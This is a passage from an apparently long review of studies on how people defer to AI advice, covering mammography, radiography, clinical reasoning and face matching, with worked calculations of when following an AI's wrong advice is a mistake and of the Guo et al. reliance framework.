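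In a more recent eye-tracking study, which Sánchez also reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that some readers didn't examine the area long enough to form an opinion they could weigh against the AI's output. An answer-first design could hide this harm, since it makes people search the whole image before they see the AI's output.

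The studies with an unaided reading of the missed cancers give quite different ranges for the share of readings that changed from right to wrong:

| Source | Found without software | Found with software | Harmed, at least | Harmed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Care | 37.4% | 30.1% | 7% | 37% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | 46% | 21% | 25% | 46% |
| Eye-tracking study, in Sánchez | 71% | 39% | 32% | 61% |
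| Bernstein and colleagues | 97.3% | 67.0% | 30% | 33% |

The eye-tracking row is rough because it uses medians. In the first two rows, most readers missed the cancers when reading without software, so even a large study would have to follow individual readers to narrow the range much.

### Opposite effects behind one average

The British trial of ImageChecker found no significant effect on how many cancers people detected. Fifty readers, 30 of them radiologists, each read 180 cases with and without the program, in random order and at least a week apart. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the 60 cancers in this set to see whether the program's effect varied between people and cases in ways the average didn't show.

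They defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program. The average was 24%, but it varied widely, and all 50 readers recalled 18 of the cancers. They scored each reader's skill as

skill = share of cancers recalled − share of healthy patients recalled.

A reader who recalls every patient with cancer and nobody else scores 1, and a reader who recalls patients at random scores 0. The score subtracts false alarms because a reader could find every cancer by recalling everyone. Without the program, readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

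The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with the program and one for readings without it. Each model estimated the chance that a reader of a given skill would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. The difference between the two estimates is the program's effect. They used the pattern of effects to divide the readers and cancers into groups:

- The 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers with the program (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8).
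- The six most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with it (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The second effect did not show in the average because so few readings fell into that group. The small gain applied to 44 × 45 = 1,980 pairs of readers and cancers and added about 32 recalls. The large loss applied to 6 × 15 = 90 pairs and removed about 13. If nothing changed in the remaining pairs, the net gain would be 19 recalls in 3,000 pairs, or 0.6 percentage points. An average over all cancers mainly reflects the easy ones, most of which the program marked correctly.

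It makes sense that the program would help with easy cancers and do harm on difficult ones. A correct mark can alert a tired or less able reader to a cancer that most readers would spot. The program had failed to mark most of the difficult cancers correctly, and trusting it could harm the performance only of readers who would have found these cancers without it. A study that included only weak readers could therefore find no harm from the program's failures, because those readers would have missed most of the difficult cancers anyway.

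The loss among the best readers needs confirmation. It amounts to about two extra missed cancers for each of six people, and Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. They chose the cutoffs after looking at the data, so the intervals are probably too narrow. They also picked out the best readers partly by their success on these same cancers without the program, so regression to the mean may account for some of the loss. The researchers doubt that this had much influence, because skill scores didn't correlate significantly with the share of cancers readers found (p = .08), but this is weak evidence with only 50 readers. A study could avoid the problem by ranking readers on one set of cases and measuring the program's effect on another.

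Old trials like this one could also make up for the shortage of specialists. Dratsch and colleagues had five very experienced radiologists, Bernstein and colleagues analysed five, and a 2026 study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* had six readers. If researchers used such a small group for a pilot, they would have few people left for the main experiment, since someone who has already read an image may remember it. The British trial already has 50 unaided readings of each cancer. The 18 cancers that every reader recalled would make good error cases for a simulated program, provided that new readers find them equally easy and still believe that a program could miss them.

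### Right answers before the advice

Experiments on prescribing have used the two main ways to find errors caused by advice. Goddard and colleagues (2014) counted how often participants changed a right answer to a wrong one after receiving advice, while Lyell and colleagues (2017) included a condition without decision support. Comparing results with such a condition can also reveal errors people make when they check less carefully because they expect a warning.

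Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used an answer-first design with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three arm or hand X-ray examinations, drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged each image without the AI's help, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its verdict on the whole examination. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on 12 of these 21 examinations. The answer key was the consensus of several reports by radiologists and reporting radiographers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with other experts.

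| | Right before AI feedback | Right after the AI's verdict | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, everyone | 62.3% | 57.5% | −4.8 |
| AI wrong, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | −9.6 |
| AI wrong, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | −4.3 |
| AI right, everyone | 49.2% | 62.6% | +13.4 |

Without AI, people scored 13.1 points higher on the examinations that the AI got wrong than on those it got right. Right advice then raised accuracy by 13.4 points and wrong advice lowered it by 4.8, a combined effect of 18.2 points. A researcher who looked only at final answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, would have found a gap of 5.1 points between accuracy with right advice (62.6) and with wrong advice (57.5). So comparing rightly and wrongly advised cases can understate the influence of advice as well as exaggerate it.

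The fall of 4.8 points is uncertain because the two figures measure different tasks. The first counts judgments of single images, and the second counts judgments of whole examinations, which contain two or more images. A fracture may be visible from one angle and hidden from another, so people might do better or worse on a whole examination even without advice. Participants also judged each examination as a whole just before they saw the AI's verdict, but the researchers left those answers out of the analysis. Those answers would have been a better baseline for measuring the effect of the verdict, but not the effect of the heatmaps, which participants had already seen.

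The size of the fall also depends on how the results are averaged. The published percentages give each examination equal weight. If each judgment has equal weight, accuracy on the examinations the AI got wrong fell by 1.5 points, from about 58.0% to 56.5%, and students' accuracy fell by about 6 points. The paper gives 225 initial judgments for these examinations, but the figures for students and radiographers add up to 255, which also fits the overall total. The final accuracy is based on 92 judgments, so its standard error alone is about 5 points, and Rainey and colleagues found no statistically significant change when the AI was wrong.

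Even a precise estimate might not apply well to experts in a clinic. The question had only two possible answers, so if the wrong initial answers were guesses, about 60% of the right ones were lucky guesses too. More than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone. Poor viewing conditions affect answers both before and after the advice, but they leave people with fewer well-founded answers to give up.

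### Doctors with faulty advice from a language model

Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested wrong advice from a language model in a randomised trial, which Sánchez reviews. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult the model's suggestions if they wished. One group had the model's original suggestions, while the other had versions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Doctors with the faulty versions reasoned less accurately.

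Both groups worked on the same cases, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. But the comparison group had error-free advice instead of no advice, so the difference between the groups combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. The trial also can't show whether the course protected anyone, because every participant had taken it.

Another trial in the same review suggests how large the benefit might be. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors complex written cases. One group could use GPT-4 and conventional resources, and the other could use only conventional resources. Such cases call for a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, so blinded experts scored the doctors' reasoning with a detailed marking scheme instead of marking it right or wrong. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval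 −4 to 8). If right suggestions helped the doctors in the newer trial as little as GPT-4 helped these doctors, most of the difference between the newer trial's groups was harm from wrong suggestions. But right suggestions may have helped more in the newer trial, because its doctors had trained in using AI. That trial could have measured the harm directly by including a third group that worked without the model.

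## Is following wrong advice on a solvable case always a mistake?

Careful case selection can show that wrong advice led people to give wrong answers on cases they would otherwise have gotten right, but not that they were unwise to follow it. The researchers know which cases the AI got wrong, while participants see only that the AI disagrees with them and have to judge whether its answer or their own is more likely to be right.

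### Who is right when a person and an AI disagree?

Suppose a question has two options, the AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases:

- Only the AI is right on 0.9 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 270.
- Only the person is right on 0.7 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 70.

The AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%. Someone who knows both accuracy figures and nothing else about the case should therefore follow the AI whenever they disagree. In 70 of every 1,000 cases, doing so will make them give up a right answer for a wrong one. The advice causes these errors, but following it is still reasonable.

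The answer is different if the person is right 98% of the time on cases of this kind. Only the AI is right on 18 cases and only the person on 98, so the AI is right in just 16% of disagreements. With *a* for the AI's accuracy and *h* for the person's, the AI's share is

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

| Person's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Disagreements per 1,000 cases | AI right in disagreements |
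|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 340 | 79% |
| 98% | 90% | 116 | 16% |
| 98% | 99% | 30 | 67% |

The share of cases where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the person is right, always equals *a* − *h*. So when they disagree, the AI is more likely than the person to be right exactly when it is more accurate on cases of that kind.

So easy cases bring the two judgements closer together. If 98% of people get a case right alone, nearly everyone who follows wrong advice on it has made an error that the advice caused. They would also have done better on average to trust their own answer, unless the AI is right more than 98% of the time on such cases. But some AI systems are that accurate, as in the last row of the table. In Xu and colleagues' data, GPT-5-mini was more accurate than the average lay participant on all nine sets of questions. On the short factual questions, it was right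 98.3% of the time, compared with 79.8% for individuals. An average participant who knew only which set a question came from should have taken the model's answer in every disagreement, even though people would have avoided some of its errors.

Someone who sees the advice straight away may still have to decide whether to work out their own answer. If they would be right 70% of the time and can't tell their good answers from their bad ones, working on the case is pointless, because they would follow an AI that is right 90% of the time anyway. If they would be right 98% of the time, working on the case raises their chance of being right from 90% to 98%, which may or may not be worth the effort. In the maze experiments, the AI was usually right 80% of the time. Someone certain to solve a maze would therefore gain an average of 0.2 cents by solving it instead of following the AI when a right answer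 paid 1 cent, and 10 cents when it paid 50. A fifth of a cent is little reward for tracing a route through a large maze, so some of the people who accepted wrong exits at the lower rate may have chosen sensibly.

### Can people tell that a case is easy for them?

The 98% in the calculation helps a person only if they can recognise the kind of case it applies to. For example, a person might face 1,200 two-option cases. They are right 98% of the time on 500 of them and guess on the other 700, so they are right 70% of the time overall. The AI is right 90% of the time on both kinds.

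- If the person can't tell the two kinds apart, the best policy is to follow the AI throughout, which gives 1,080 right answers (90%).
- If the person can tell them apart, they should trust themselves on the easy cases and the AI on the rest, which gives 490 + 630 = 1,120 right answers (93%).

Under the first policy, the person gives up 49 right answers on easy cases. A researcher would consider these excellent error cases because almost everyone gets them right on their own, but the person still followed the best policy available to them.

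Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" standard is based on whether the AI was "expected to outperform the human". They point out that this expectation depends on the information available. A person might know only how accurate the AI has been in the past, and deciding on that basis alone can't make the pair more accurate than its better member. They might also recognise features of the case, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or they might know that one type of recommendation is more reliable than another. If an AI rarely raises false alarms, it makes sense to accept its alarms and scrutinise its all-clears. An explanation can also help, though Fok and Weld argue that it rarely does unless people can use it to check the answer.

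Average accuracy can hide the cases on which people should trust themselves. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays. The radiologists weren't consistently better on average, but they beat all eight algorithms on a group containing nearly 30% of patients. The researchers found this group by statistical analysis, but a radiologist looking at one X-ray may not know whether the patient belongs to it.

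Whether following wrong advice is a mistake also depends on how well people know their own ability. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people update their beliefs after AI recommendations, describes earlier work in which how much equally able people benefited from an AI depended on how accurately they judged their own ability. Confidence ratings taken before the advice help screen out lucky guesses, and they can also show whether people knew that a case was easy for them. If people who say they are "very sure" are right 98% of the time, and the AI is right much less often on the same cases, those who then follow its wrong advice have ignored evidence they had. But researchers have little ground for calling people unwise if they were no surer on the easy cases than on the hard ones.

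### What if people and AI make the same mistakes?

People and AI often fail on the same cases, so their errors aren't independent. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and those of AI models, compared with 0.60 between the two models. Applying a correlation of 0.41 to the earlier figures, with the AI still right 90% of the time, gives:

| Person's accuracy | AI right in disagreements, independent errors | AI right in disagreements, correlated errors |
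|---|---|---|
| 70% | 79% | 94% |
| 98% | 16% | 1% |

Correlation makes disagreements rarer and more one-sided, but it doesn't change which party is more often right when they disagree. If overall accuracy stays the same, each extra case that both get wrong removes one case where only the AI was right and one where only the person was right, so the gap between the two is still *a* − *h*. In Shi and colleagues' data, only Claude Sonnet was right on 15.5% of questions and only the human committee on 12.7%. The difference of 2.8 points is also the difference in their overall accuracy. A committee that deferred whenever it disagreed with Sonnet would therefore have gained only 2.8 points, because it would have given up almost as many right answers as it gained.

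Correlated errors make agreement less reassuring. When the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the two are wrong in 5% of the cases where they agree if their errors are independent, but in 11% if the correlation is 0.41. Someone who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will be too confident and may stop checking too soon.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that the AI has already taken a test result into account, and so counts the result twice. In the paper's mathematical model, double-counting can make a person's decisions worse than they would have been without AI, even if the AI's advice contains useful information. This happens when the AI is weak and draws on much of the same evidence as the person. According to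 *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a study of professional radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found this neglect in practice. The radiologists also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, so people can misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with the AI's without being too deferential to it.

All these calculations assume that the person knows how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a cautious person should do without that knowledge. Their forecaster knows how accurate her own forecasts are and how closely they resemble the AI's, but has only a minimum estimate of how well the AI's forecasts match the truth. If her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, giving the AI's forecast a little weight is guaranteed to help on average. If they are positively correlated, the guarantee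 holds only if the AI is good enough, or her own forecasts poor enough, to offset the correlation. Byun and Wilder compared real forecasts by people and language models and found that their errors were positively correlated.

A participant who doesn't know how accurate the AI is could reasonably ignore it, and one who assumes it is better than they are might also be reasonable to follow it. Researchers who want to judge whether participants deferred wisely should tell them the AI's accuracy or give them enough feedback to learn it.

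### A benchmark for sensible reliance

Judged by accuracy, people in the used-car study relied on the AI too little, even though they followed its wrong advice more than half the time. The AI was right on 75% of the listings, so anyone who accepted all its verdicts would have scored 75%, while the groups averaged between 62% and 67%. Mishra and colleagues also report that when people overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

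Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition confuses following the AI too often or too rarely overall with following it on the wrong cases. To separate these problems, they define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's.

They then compare people's results with those of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each party is right in such circumstances, and picks the better bet. Four scores matter:

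- The baseline is the score from always using the person's own answers or always using the AI's, whichever is higher.
- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score. People over-rely if they take the AI's side more often than this decision-maker would, and under-rely if they take it less often.
- The constrained benchmark is the best possible score for someone who takes the AI's side exactly as often as people did, but on the best-chosen cases.
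- The last score is what people actually achieved.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and people's actual score, and it comes from following the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, which is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add.

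We can work through this question with data from the answer-first block of the face-matching experiment if we treat all 86 participants as one decision-maker. They made 3,440 decisions and disagreed with the AI 530 times. The AI was right in 338 of these disagreements.

| Policy | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first answer | 3,036 | 88.3% |
| Always take the AI's answer (baseline) | 3,182 | 92.5% |
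| What people did, with 231 switches | 3,205 | 93.2% |
| The best 231 switches (constrained benchmark) | 3,267 | 95.0% |
| Switch only when the AI is right (benchmark) | 3,374 | 98.1% |

Combining the two sets of answers could have added up to 192 right answers to the baseline. People gained 23 of these, lost 107 by switching too rarely, and lost 62 by switching on the wrong cases. They sided with the AI in 44% of disagreements. Someone who always knew which was right would have done so in 64%, and someone who couldn't tell should have done so every time. The group was therefore probably too reluctant to follow the AI, even though the 31 right answers people gave up for wrong advice look like overreliance on their own.

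The benchmark in this table is too generous, because nobody could know who was right in every disagreement. Guo and colleagues face the same difficulty whenever each case is unique, as with written reviews, because they cannot count how often the AI is right on identical cases. They calculate an upper limit by treating every outcome as knowable, which amounts to judging with hindsight, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and estimating accuracy within each group. They report that their conclusions held under both.

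### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments, and it changed the interpretation of each.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, giving them different kinds of AI help. They measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's answer, and found that both trust and accuracy rose as people got more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues found that the AI was so much better than people at this task that even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained very little from considering people's own answers. The experiment was therefore poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Rejecting the AI's advice was also usually unwise.

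Two of Lai and Tan's displays, a statement of the AI's accuracy and a heatmap of influential words, led to similar reliance losses, but people who saw the accuracy statement had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people tell when the AI was better than they were. But the stated accuracy was the same for every review, so it can't have identified the AI's errors directly. It may have led people to override the AI only when they felt very sure.

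Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested people on LSAT questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations made no detectable further improvement. Because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, Bansal and colleagues suspected that they caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poorly choosing which questions to follow it on. Helping people tell which answers to doubt might therefore have improved their performance much more than making them more sceptical in general.

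In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the other saw it only after making their own. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that the achievable scores differed slightly between the groups, and that people who predicted first did better relative to those scores. This group had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought them closer to the right overall level of reliance without helping them see which advice to reject.

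The framework requires each person's own answer, and it assumes that the final answer is either that answer or the AI's. It therefore doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people can choose a number between the two. It also doesn't show whether people follow advice on the wrong cases because they misjudge the AI or because they misjudge themselves.

### The case for counting preventable errors anyway

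A hospital that asks a doctor to review an AI's diagnoses wants the doctor to catch its mistakes. If the doctor had the right diagnosis and gave it up for the AI's wrong one, the review failed, even if the doctor had sensible reasons. Raees and Papangelis similarly say that accepting everything from a highly accurate system may produce good results but isn't appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. If a doctor reviewed this way, the hospital would get the same diagnoses without the review.

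Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser argue in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) that a second reader improves safety only if it fails on different cases from the first. In their hypothetical hospital with 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the AI is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. Clinicians would make 95 errors working alone and 75 if they deferred to the AI in every disagreement. Deferring is therefore reasonable for a clinician who knows only these totals, but 60 of the 75 errors are ones the clinician would have avoided working alone.

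The hospital can do things an individual clinician can't, such as sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. If that clinician settled 80% of the 140 disagreements correctly, 28 errors would remain, and the 15 errors that both parties made would bring the total to 43. The hospital can thus use a count of caused errors to detect a badly designed review process, even when everyone in it has behaved reasonably.

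Shi and colleagues' data show why overall accuracy can't replace such a count. In one task, committees judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Committees working alone judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans correctly. The figure was 81.2% with one kind of AI help and 84.9% with another, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Approving a dangerous plan may do far more damage than rejecting a harmless one. The comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the decline.

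A strategy-based standard can account for this if it weighs the seriousness of errors as well as their probability. Suppose a reviewer thinks a plan is unsafe, the AI says it is safe, and the AI is right in 79% of such disagreements. If approving an unsafe plan is ten times as serious as rejecting a safe one, the expected loss from following the AI is 0.21 × 10 = 2.1, compared with 0.79 from rejecting the plan. The reviewer should reject it even though the AI is probably right. Guo and colleagues' framework lets researchers account for this by choosing how to score each kind of error. Judging deference only by who was more likely to be right is adequate when all errors are about equally serious.

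Counting preventable errors doesn't require blaming anyone for them. Aviation researchers had a similar dispute about "complacency", the label for operators who fail to notice that an automated system has gone wrong. Aerossurance's article on safety investigations, *Complacency*, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who object that using the label means blaming operators for failing to detect signals. Someone with ten instruments to watch should look less often at the most reliable one, and will then miss some of its rare failures. An investigator can record the missed failure and recommend an alarm without deciding that the operator was careless. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) likewise classifies outcomes by whether the AI's advice was better or worse than what the person would have produced alone, regardless of the person's reasons.

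Researchers who want to say that people deferred too much need a standard for how much is too much, and the field has not agreed on one. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three in use. One counts reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than the AI is right. By that standard, the best policy in many experiments would be excessive reliance. If an AI is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and a person can't tell which advice is wrong, accepting all of it gives 90% accuracy, while accepting a random 90% of it gives only 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Another standard counts reliance as excessive when people accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which would detect only people who do worse than choosing at random.

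The remaining standard compares two rates: how often people accept wrong advice when they would have been right alone, and how often they accept right advice when they would have been wrong alone. In the face-matching experiment these rates were 16% and 59%, so reliance wasn't excessive by this standard. The standard accounts for people's own answers, but it ignores how many cases of each kind there are and how serious each error is.

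The evidence a researcher needs therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Reviewers let the AI's errors through | How often final answers on error cases are wrong, whatever the reason |
| The advice caused errors | The same cases answered without advice, preferably cases that people usually get right |
| People followed the AI too often | How often the AI was right in disagreements, what people knew about its accuracy, and what errors cost |
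| People followed the AI on the wrong cases | People's own answers, and signs they could have used to tell good advice from bad |

An experiment with easy error cases and a no-aid baseline can support the claims in the first two rows. The third also requires enough cases with right advice that look just as easy. If the AI is wrong on 4 of 20 of these easy-looking cases and people get 95% of them right alone, it will be right in only about 17% of disagreements, so switching to its answer will usually be wrong. If it is wrong on 1 in 100, it will be right in 84% of disagreements, and someone who follows it on that one case makes a caused error but had good reason to follow the advice.
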